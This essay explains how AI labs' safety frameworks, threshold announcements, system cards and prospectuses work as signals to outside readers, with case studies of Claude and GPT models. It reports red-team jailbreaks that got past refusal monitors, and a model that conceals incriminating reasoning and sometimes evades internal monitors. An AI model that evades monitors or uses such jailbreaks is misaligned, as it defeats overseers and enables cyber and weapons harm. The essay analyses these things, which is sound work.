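# AI lab safety disclosures as signals to regulators, insurers and buyers

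## Lab safety disclosures and the people who read them

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish many safety disclosures, which are documents about the dangers of their own products, including policies for handling dangerous models, test results and accounts of things that went wrong. Outsiders depend on these disclosures because the lab holds most of the evidence, having trained the model, run most of the tests and kept the logs. They decide whether to regulate a lab, insure it, buy from it or invest in it based partly on what they read.

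### The documents, in the order of a model's life

The first disclosure is usually the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. It often appears before the model exists. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Labs write their own frameworks and can change them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes and the board approves them.

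Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the safety nonprofit METR, explains that the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, also makes the commitments in that framework binding, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation. Anthropic handles the statute in separate compliance documents, so one company can have two frameworks, only one of which the state can enforce. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is the weaker text and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Readers who hear that a lab has promised something "in its framework" therefore need to check which framework is meant.

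After testing a new model, a lab may issue a threshold announcement, usually when it releases the model. The announcement states publicly that the model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability defined in the lab's framework) and that the matching safeguards apply. Some announcements are precautionary designations, which a lab makes when it has not shown that the model has the capability but cannot rule it out. For example, Anthropic made a precautionary designation when it activated its "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. None of the duties that Kodama and Chen list explicitly requires a threshold announcement, but a California developer that ignored a threshold in its binding framework would risk a fine.

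A system card, or model card, is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The contents vary a good deal between labs, so readers can infer little from the name. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, found that OpenAI's cards cover safety tests before and after release and include outside evaluations, while Meta's 22 cards mostly explain the systems that rank content on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft publishes similar information in "Transparency Notes". SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a lab may include that report in its system card.

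A periodic risk report is published at regular intervals rather than with each model release. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal model that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, presents an argument in numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and has a section on where the argument might fail. The public version omits some passages, and the company's policy is to disclose that each redaction exists. California has a narrower requirement, under which large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are not released to the public.

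A lab normally writes an incident report after something has gone wrong, though a victim or an outside investigator may publish an account too. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people face imminent death or serious injury. Labs that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments for complying with the EU AI Act, have between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. These deadlines apply to reports to authorities. A lab has much more freedom over what it includes in a blog post about the same event.

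The share prospectus comes last, and only if a lab sells stock to the public. United States securities law requires it, and the company prepares it with its lawyers and bankers. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The public filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October, and the company priced its shares on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The prospectus cover states that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has judged the accuracy or adequacy of the contents. A legal duty to publish a document does not mean that an official has checked it, and this is also true of the other five documents.

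### Thresholds and safeguards: one example

The simplest threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. For example, a model that could coach a chemistry graduate through the steps that used to require an experienced specialist would reach the threshold, but one that only repeats a textbook's account of how toxins act on the body would not.

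Safeguards are the measures that a threshold calls for. Some guard against misuse by people who use the model as the lab offers it, while security measures guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For misuse, Anthropic lists classifier guards (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), exemptions from those guards for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find a way past them. Among other security precautions, Anthropic recommends central control over third-party applications and software updates, which makes opportunistic theft harder.

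Security against theft and filters against misuse can each fail while the other works. A thief who has the weights can run the model on his own machines, without the lab's filters. Excellent security does not stop a paying customer from using prompts to get past those filters. A lab's statement that "safeguards are in place" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which safeguards and whom they are meant to stop.

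For each threshold in the policy, Anthropic lists its own plan in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if others don't. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop *novel* weapons, it suggests that the industry adopt security roughly at "SL4", the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already has, applied to more uses. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Calvin sees the same change as abandoning a promise to slow down or stop. Both descriptions fit the text, but they differ over how much a unilateral promise was worth.

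Other thresholds leave more to judgement. Anthropic itself decides whether its threshold for automated AI research has been met. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation.

### Informing and persuading

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the case for disclosure. Reporting makes developers and officials aware of new risks. It gives policymakers enough information about the technology to write sensible rules. It also puts pressure on careless labs to spend more on safety, because outsiders who can verify safety claims will scrutinise the companies that make them.

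All of these benefits depend on readers changing their behaviour, so advocates of disclosure want it to influence regulators and buyers. But a lab that expects to influence its readers also has a motive to choose its words for their effect. In the worst case, the result is safetywashing, which means presenting something as safety progress when it does little to reduce risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation and then listed the voluntary steps his company had taken towards them. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* summarises the steps: a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, more than 100 additional employees moved to safety projects, and over 18,000 security issues found and fixed. The disclosure is both information about risk and an argument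 to legislators, from a company that would find rules modelled on its own practice easier to meet than some rivals would. That advantage does not make the rules bad or the measures fake.

Investors were reading the essay too, since it appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that the shares were up about 10% that day. It gave no cause, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

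### What each audience wants to know

**Regulators** want to know what a model can do, what the lab is about to build and whether its precautions work. Kolt and colleagues list the information governments would need, most of which is held by the company: descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, usage trends, safety test results and near misses. They note that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. Without comparable information, officials cannot assess an AI system's risks for themselves. Kolt and colleagues add that the agency receiving a report must have the technical competence to understand it and the security to keep it secret, and they believe governments still had to build this capacity.

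Insurers must price harm that has not happened yet. They want to know how often a system is likely to cause a loss, how large the loss could be, and whether one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from many policyholders at once. They cannot observe how a lab's safeguards perform from day to day, and a newly released model has no loss history.

Customers want to know whether the product is safe for the job they have in mind. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe what a buyer can learn from a good system card, such as which uses are out of scope, how reliably the system performs, and which known weaknesses call for a human check. Procurement and legal staff also want to know where the training data came from. A company that builds a lab's model into its own software adds data, tools and permissions that the lab never tested, so even a candid disclosure from the lab covers only part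 of the buyer's risk. System cards also lack a common format, which makes suppliers harder to compare.

**Investors** want to know what could reduce the value of their shares, whether an accident, a lawsuit, a theft or a new law. They also want to know how much profit management would give up for safety, which accounts don't show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay to reduce it. The public has wider concerns than shareholders do, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else.

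Rival labs, independent scientists and journalists also read safety disclosures, and no single document can satisfy every reader. Details that would help an official judge a lab's security might also help a thief defeat it, and training methods are trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues therefore proposed separate channels. Only governments would receive information about development and deployment. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to developers that contribute their own reports.

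### Signals, talk and proof

In economics, a **signal** is an observable act or statement from which an audience infers something it cannot see directly, such as how careful a lab is. **Cheap talk** is a statement that costs nothing to make and nobody can check, so a careless lab could make it as easily as a careful one. A **costly signal** is an act that a careless lab would find too expensive to imitate. **Verifiable disclosure** is information that a lab can withhold but that others can check once the lab shares it.

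Amodei's essay contains material for each category. A sentence about how seriously a company takes safety is cheap talk, even when it is sincere. Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal systems can verify the figure of 18,000 security issues, so the company's agreement in October to an independent assessment by METR is relevant if METR's access extends that far. The training delay may be a costly signal, since Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Reuters highlighted a less demanding measure in the same package, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days.

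Even when people agree that a choice was costly, they can disagree about why a company made it. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reports, Amodei defended Anthropic by listing costly choices it had made, including holding back a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

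### From model cards to legal duties

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in a paper posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a machine learning model and states its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. The proposal was not about catastrophic risk. Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product, and that a description of the model alone will miss it.

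The purpose of these disclosures widened in 2023, when several leading developers promised the United States government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. President Biden's October executive order required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. His successor rescinded it, but California later used the same figure to define which developers its own law covers.

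At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks of this type, including the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. In a report on its progress, Anthropic (2025) noted that the core requirements of the various voluntary schemes had much in common. The frameworks also kept changing. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, so a quotation from a lab's framework needs a date.

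Much of the shift from voluntary commitments to legal requirements happened in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combined published information, independent testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. They endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, addresses many of the same topics, though it relies more on publication than on outside testing. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice have had to meet its terms since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which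 applies from 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California does and allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

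## Reading a statement that a model has triggered a lab's protections

A threshold announcement often reaches its readers as a single label, such as "ASL-3" or "Critical". The label bundles several claims that rest on different evidence, so it helps to take the announcement apart before deciding what to believe. A reader can look for five parts:

1. The threshold: what a model must be able to do to reach it, in whose hands and against what kind of target.
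2. The evidence: which tests the lab ran, whether outsiders ran any, and which results point the other way.
3. The decision rule: whether the lab claims to have shown the capability, or only to have failed to rule it out.
4. The safeguards: which measures the lab switched on, and which attackers they aim to stop.
5. The remaining risk: what the lab admits could still go wrong.

A lab may trigger its protections because it found that a model meets the danger threshold or because it could not rule that out, and a headline can easily omit which. The case for acting without proof is that waiting for it would mean releasing some dangerous models unprotected while tests continued, which could lead to deaths, whereas restricting a harmless model mostly causes expense and inconvenience. But because precautionary designations will sometimes cover harmless models, they are weaker evidence about a model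 than a finding that it meets the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The threshold for these protections was an earlier version of Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons, and it covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones.

The evidence came from proxy tasks, which resemble steps in making a weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that the model's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests, which included virology problems, attempts to get past DNA suppliers' screening of orders,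 and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon.

Anthropic's post *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. Anthropic's policy at the time required them unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic also wanted the protections running before a model certainly needed them, and it kept the option of removing them if further tests were reassuring. The post also makes the much firmer claim that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4, and readers should judge the two claims separately.

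The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. For the other three, Anthropic relied mainly on earlier measures, such as training the model to refuse. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit slows down a thief who tries to copy them and makes the theft easier to catch. The controls mainly target sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, so the ASL-3 label tells a reader little about protection against theft by a government.

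Anthropic wrote that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect". Outside testers had found a few potentially effective **jailbreaks** (prompting techniques that get a model past its restrictions), and the company had worked out fixes. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many forbidden requests, and did not aim to stop narrower ones.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "High" cyber capability, February 2026

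GPT-5.3-Codex is an OpenAI model for writing software, and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, one for each skill that the company had found in every past attack of this severity. Puzzles from hacking competitions test whether a model can find and exploit flaws, CVE-Bench tests how consistently it can attack web applications, and Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out complete operations in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on the puzzles and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. It improved much more on Cyber Range, solving 12 of 15 scenarios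 where its predecessor solved 8. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, so the score measures what the model can sometimes do, and an attacker might need more reliability.

OpenAI calls success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Earlier models had failed at least one, so OpenAI could rule High out. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, which meant OpenAI could no longer rule High out on that basis, but the company still had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. Irregular, an outside security firm, found some evidence that it had not when the model solved none of a set of multi-stage attacks with realistic constraints.

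OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added a two-stage monitor that screens conversations about cybersecurity, and set up a vetting programme for security professionals. Ordinary logged-in users still had the advanced capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. The "High" label therefore did not mean that OpenAI reserved those capabilities for vetted customers.

The card is unusually specific about the remaining risk. OpenAI lists six problems, including malicious users who pass vetting, banned users who return under new names, and attackers who split a campaign into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI also warns that false alarms could delay the discovery of a real attacker. It still concluded, based partly on an internal report it did not publish, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The release later led to a legal dispute.

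### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity level in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

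In less than four weeks, OpenAI moved from precautionary statements about Astra to a finding. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company believes Astra does meet it.

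More evidence had arrived in between, and it varies in quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's training data may have included some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then assembled a test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra still far outperformed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

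The expert-led trials are more persuasive. OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or direction. After 29 hours, it had broken out of a browser's protections. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. In a separate trial, it took under 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

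Irregular's results are harder to match to the threshold. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against hardened systems, and its first route requires success against *many* of them, while the card describes two such successes in detail. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the product names and configurations, since the flaws may still be open, but outsiders therefore can't compare its targets with Irregular's. The evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws on its own is strong, but the claim that it can do so across many hardened systems rests more on OpenAI's judgement.

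OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, trained the model to resist jailbreaks, and added a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also delayed parts of the model's development. OpenAI concluded that these measures were sufficient for release. But its *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. These weaknesses affect the monitor, one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. The monitor also runs while the model works, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes.

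### Claude Opus 5.5 and the line between CB-1 and CB-2, September 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so the announcement has a separate decision rule for each threshold.

The system cards for earlier models in the series show how the rules for CB-1 and CB-2 differ. Anthropic *treats* these models as having CB-1 capabilities, which activates the safeguards without requiring proof. It *judges* that they fall short of CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July 2026 Anthropic again concluded that CB-1 but not CB-2 applied to Claude Opus 5, and it later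 gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

A "not crossed" finding depends heavily on how the lab defines the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The earlier text described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer text describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a reader comparing findings from before and after the change should still check which wording applied to each.

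The evidence is also difficult to collect, since nobody can safely test whether a model's design for a new weapon would work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a similar finding, notes that Anthropic's case depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of was from May. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that this kind of gap biases labs towards concluding that a threshold was "not crossed", because missing evidence counts in the model's favour, and it proposes intermediate warning levels. It also notes that Anthropic introduced protections aimed at both thresholds for Mythos 5, despite its finding on CB-2. That reduces the harm if the finding was wrong, but it also suggests that the company did not want to rely on the finding alone.

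| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 and predecessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic training to get or use weapons of mass destruction | "High": removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | "Critical": zero-days in many hardened systems, or new end-to-end attacks on them | CB-1: known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2: novel ones |
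| Evidence | Better scores on proxy tasks; reports from outside testers | Passed three in-house tests; solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks | Broke a browser and an operating system unaided; Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets | Human-run and automated tests; for Mythos 5, a "much less clear" judgement on CB-2 |
| Decision rule | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out in August; judged to meet the threshold in September | Treated as CB-1; judged not to reach CB-2 |
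| Safeguards | Classifiers for biological weapons; security against non-state thieves | Refusals, monitoring, account bans, vetting | Stronger refusals, restricted access, monitoring of reasoning and actions | Chemical and biological misuse protections, the same for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Remaining risk | New jailbreaks; narrow jailbreaks out of scope | Six listed problems, including undiscovered universal jailbreaks | Monitor may miss or be too late for harmful actions | Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if unsafeguarded |

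### Two messages in one statement

A lab's safety framework ties safeguards to a capability, so when the lab announces that it has activated them, it also implies that the model may be powerful enough to need them. That implication raises a reader's estimate of the risk, while the sign that the lab is being careful lowers it.

Journalists have interpreted the same event differently. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* led with the precautions, while Mathrubhumi's *Too dangerous for public?* led with the danger. Coverage of the ASL-3 announcement a year earlier was similarly divided. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) presented it as a sign of how powerful AI systems had become, while Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, emphasised the protections.

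Some simple arithmetic shows when each message should win. Harm requires both that the model has the dangerous capability and that the safeguards fail to contain it, so the reader can multiply two probabilities:

risk = (chance of the capability) × (chance that safeguards fail, if the model has it)

Suppose that before the announcement a reader estimates a 20% chance that the model has the capability and a 50% chance that its safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. After the announcement, she raises her estimate for the capability to 70%. The risk then falls to 7% if she thinks the new safeguards fail 10% of the time, but rises to 14% if she thinks they fail 20% of the time. It stays at 10% if the failure rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%.

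These numbers are invented, but the relationship is general. If the estimated chance of the capability is multiplied by 3.5, the estimated chance of safeguard failure must be divided by 3.5 for the risk to stay the same. A reader who believes the claim about the model's capability but assumes the safeguards don't reduce the risk would estimate that risk at 35%.

The decision rule affects how much the reader should raise her estimate of the capability. A precautionary designation might raise it to only 40%, and then safeguards that fail up to 25% of the time would leave her no more worried than before. If the lab later reports that the model does meet the threshold and she moves to 95%, the break-even failure rate drops to about 10.5%. OpenAI changed its wording on Astra in this way, so readers needed better evidence about the safeguards than they did after the August statement.

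A higher figure after an announcement means that the reader had underestimated the model's abilities. The announcement itself did not make the model more dangerous. The calculation leaves out how bad the harm would be and how many people would attempt it.

### The charge of advertising

Sceptics say threshold announcements are advertisements that also make the lab look responsible. A model that can break into a hardened browser is presumably also good at ordinary programming, which customers pay for.

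Some of the labs' publicity fits the charge. OpenAI opened its safety overview for Astra by calling it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and announced the Critical designation in the next sentence. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also briefed reporters on the finding two days before the launch. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, although OpenAI had not confirmed that the model had this capability and simply could not rule it out. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quoted him in a story about the company's lead in programming.

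Anthropic's language also varied with the audience. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesise something like COVID. Kaplan hedged, but his example leaves a stronger impression than the company's statement that it had not determined whether the model needed extra protection.

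The labs reply that precaution requires these steps. Anthropic argues that tests take longer to interpret as a model approaches a threshold, so a lab that waits for certainty may act too late. It also expected to need practice with the new protections. OpenAI gave transparency as its reason for disclosing the possible change in Astra's capabilities before the model's release. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop paying customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, a drawback that would be unusual to mention in an advertisement.

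The reply is convincing about the safeguards but less so about the publicity. Precaution can explain why a lab restricts a model, but not why its chief executive drops the hedge from a social media post. Still, a lab that restricted a model without announcing it would confuse its users and give outsiders nothing to check. A commercial motive does not make the capability false, and it can also work the other way, since a lab that wants to avoid costly restrictions has a reason to find that its model falls short of the threshold. Readers can compare the publicity with the system card. If the executive writes "hits" where the card has "cannot rule out", they should use the card's wording.

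### Whether the safeguards work

A threshold announcement is a lab's claim that it has switched safeguards on, not proof that they work. The labs' own tests show why this difference matters.

Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI paid testers to use earlier versions of the model to attack the monitor that screens conversations. In 1,375 hours they found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. In a second exercise, testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI did not think the jailbreaks its own testers found were a reason to hold back the model, because an attacker would still face other safeguards, such as account bans.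 That may be right, but a reader could not learn any of this from the "High" label alone. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a later model, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided.

The results for Astra are better. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the safeguards while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, and the company took steps to block them. It later added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

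A refusal rate from testing does not establish how often safeguards will fail against real attackers, who can try more than once. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. The remaining 8.5% is below the 14% break-even point, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 16% in two attempts and about 59% in ten. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra's monitors and account bans should stop some attackers who get past the refusals. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than 8.5%.

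The announcement also doesn't show whether the lab has followed its own framework. Obsolete notes that Anthropic itself judged whether it had complied when it released Opus 4. An announcement about one model doesn't show that competing models are safer, either. A rival that has announced nothing may have a weaker model, but it may also have a higher threshold or less thorough tests.

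## Judging whether a safety statement is credible

A true statement about safety can still be poor evidence of a lab's care if a careless lab would have made it too.

Suppose half of all labs are careful, and 90% of the careful ones claim that they hold back dangerous models until the safeguards are ready. If 60% of careless labs make the same claim, then among 200 labs, 90 careful ones and 60 careless ones make it. A reader who hears the claim should put the chance that the lab is careful at 90 out of 150, or 60%, which is only a little higher than the 50% she started with. If only 10% of careless labs make the claim, the chance is 90 out of 100, or 90%.

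Careful labs behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the careless ones. Three independent claims that would each raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 60% would together raise it to about 77%. Repeated weak claims raise it less than that, because a lab that makes one will probably make the others, whether or not it is careful.

Four economic models help explain when careless parties can imitate careful ones. Economists built them to describe job applicants, advisers, shopkeepers and company managers, so a reader has to check how well the assumptions fit an AI lab.

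### Costs that fall harder on the careless

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. They can see the applicant's education, which is the applicant's choice and takes time, effort and money. Spence's critical assumption is that more productive applicants need less time, effort or money to get the same education. Without that difference, applicants facing the same wages would all choose the same amount of education, and employers would learn nothing from it.

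In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value each and another produces 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he skips education and earns 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he studies. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, so employers can use education to identify the more productive workers even though it doesn't make anyone more productive. If employers required only 0.8, the less productive worker would keep 1.2 by studying, and both groups would do it.

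The test is whether the act would have hurt a careless lab more than a careful one. Letting outside testers publish whatever they find passes, because a lab with weak safeguards can expect more embarrassing findings. An expensive safety conference fails, because it costs every lab about the same. Economists call that kind of spending burned money. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts it with Spence's signals, which are harder for some types of sender to send than for others. Burned money can still be informative if careful labs gain more than careless ones from being believed, but readers can't infer that from the amount spent.

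AI labs fit some of Spence's conditions badly. In his model, employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and correct their beliefs. Readers of a safety statement may wait years for an accident, and if none happens, they may not know whether the lab was careful or lucky. Spence's job applicants also enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers have to rely on the cost of education instead. A large lab, however, publishes often enough for readers to compare its earlier promises with its later conduct.

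### What a lab can convey by talking

Even cheap talk can be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) modelled a sender who has private information and a receiver whose decision affects them both. When their interests partly conflict, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests are, the more informative the messages can be. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem still holds.

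A simple example shows where the vagueness comes from. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the lab knows the true figure. The regulator wants its strictness to equal the risk, while the lab wants it to be 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the level it wants. If the regulator believed exact figures, a lab with a risk of 50 would report 40. Once the regulator learned to add 10, the lab would report 30, and exact figures would soon be worthless.

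Two vague messages can still be credible, however. Labs with a risk below 70 say "low" and the rest say "high". The regulator responds with the average of each range, 35 or 85. A lab at exactly 70 would like a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one message. Labs below 70 prefer to say "low" and labs above it prefer to say "high", so labs report their range honestly. If the lab's preferred strictness were only 5 points below the risk, three messages could be credible. At 25 points or more, the regulator could learn nothing from what labs say.

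In this example, the reassuring message covers 70% of the range and the alarming one covers 30%, so reassurance from a lab that wants lenient treatment narrows the range less than a warning does. The credibility of cheap talk depends on how far the lab's interests differ from the reader's on the point in question. Neither a lab nor a regulator wants a catastrophe, so the regulator has reason to take an urgent private warning seriously before there is proof. Their interests are much less aligned on whether a new rule should delay a profitable release.

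Labs also talk to several audiences and may want opposite reactions from them. A lab would like investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is manageable. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extended the cheap-talk model to more than one receiver and found that public messages can sometimes be informative when private ones can't. An exaggeration that pleases one audience may hurt the lab with the other, which is a reason to prefer a public statement to a private reassurance. Goltsman and Pavlov also found that a sender may convey more by combining public and private messages than with either alone. That gives some theoretical support to the separate reporting channels that Kolt and colleagues proposed, provided that labs keep publishing too.

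### Why silence should look like bad news

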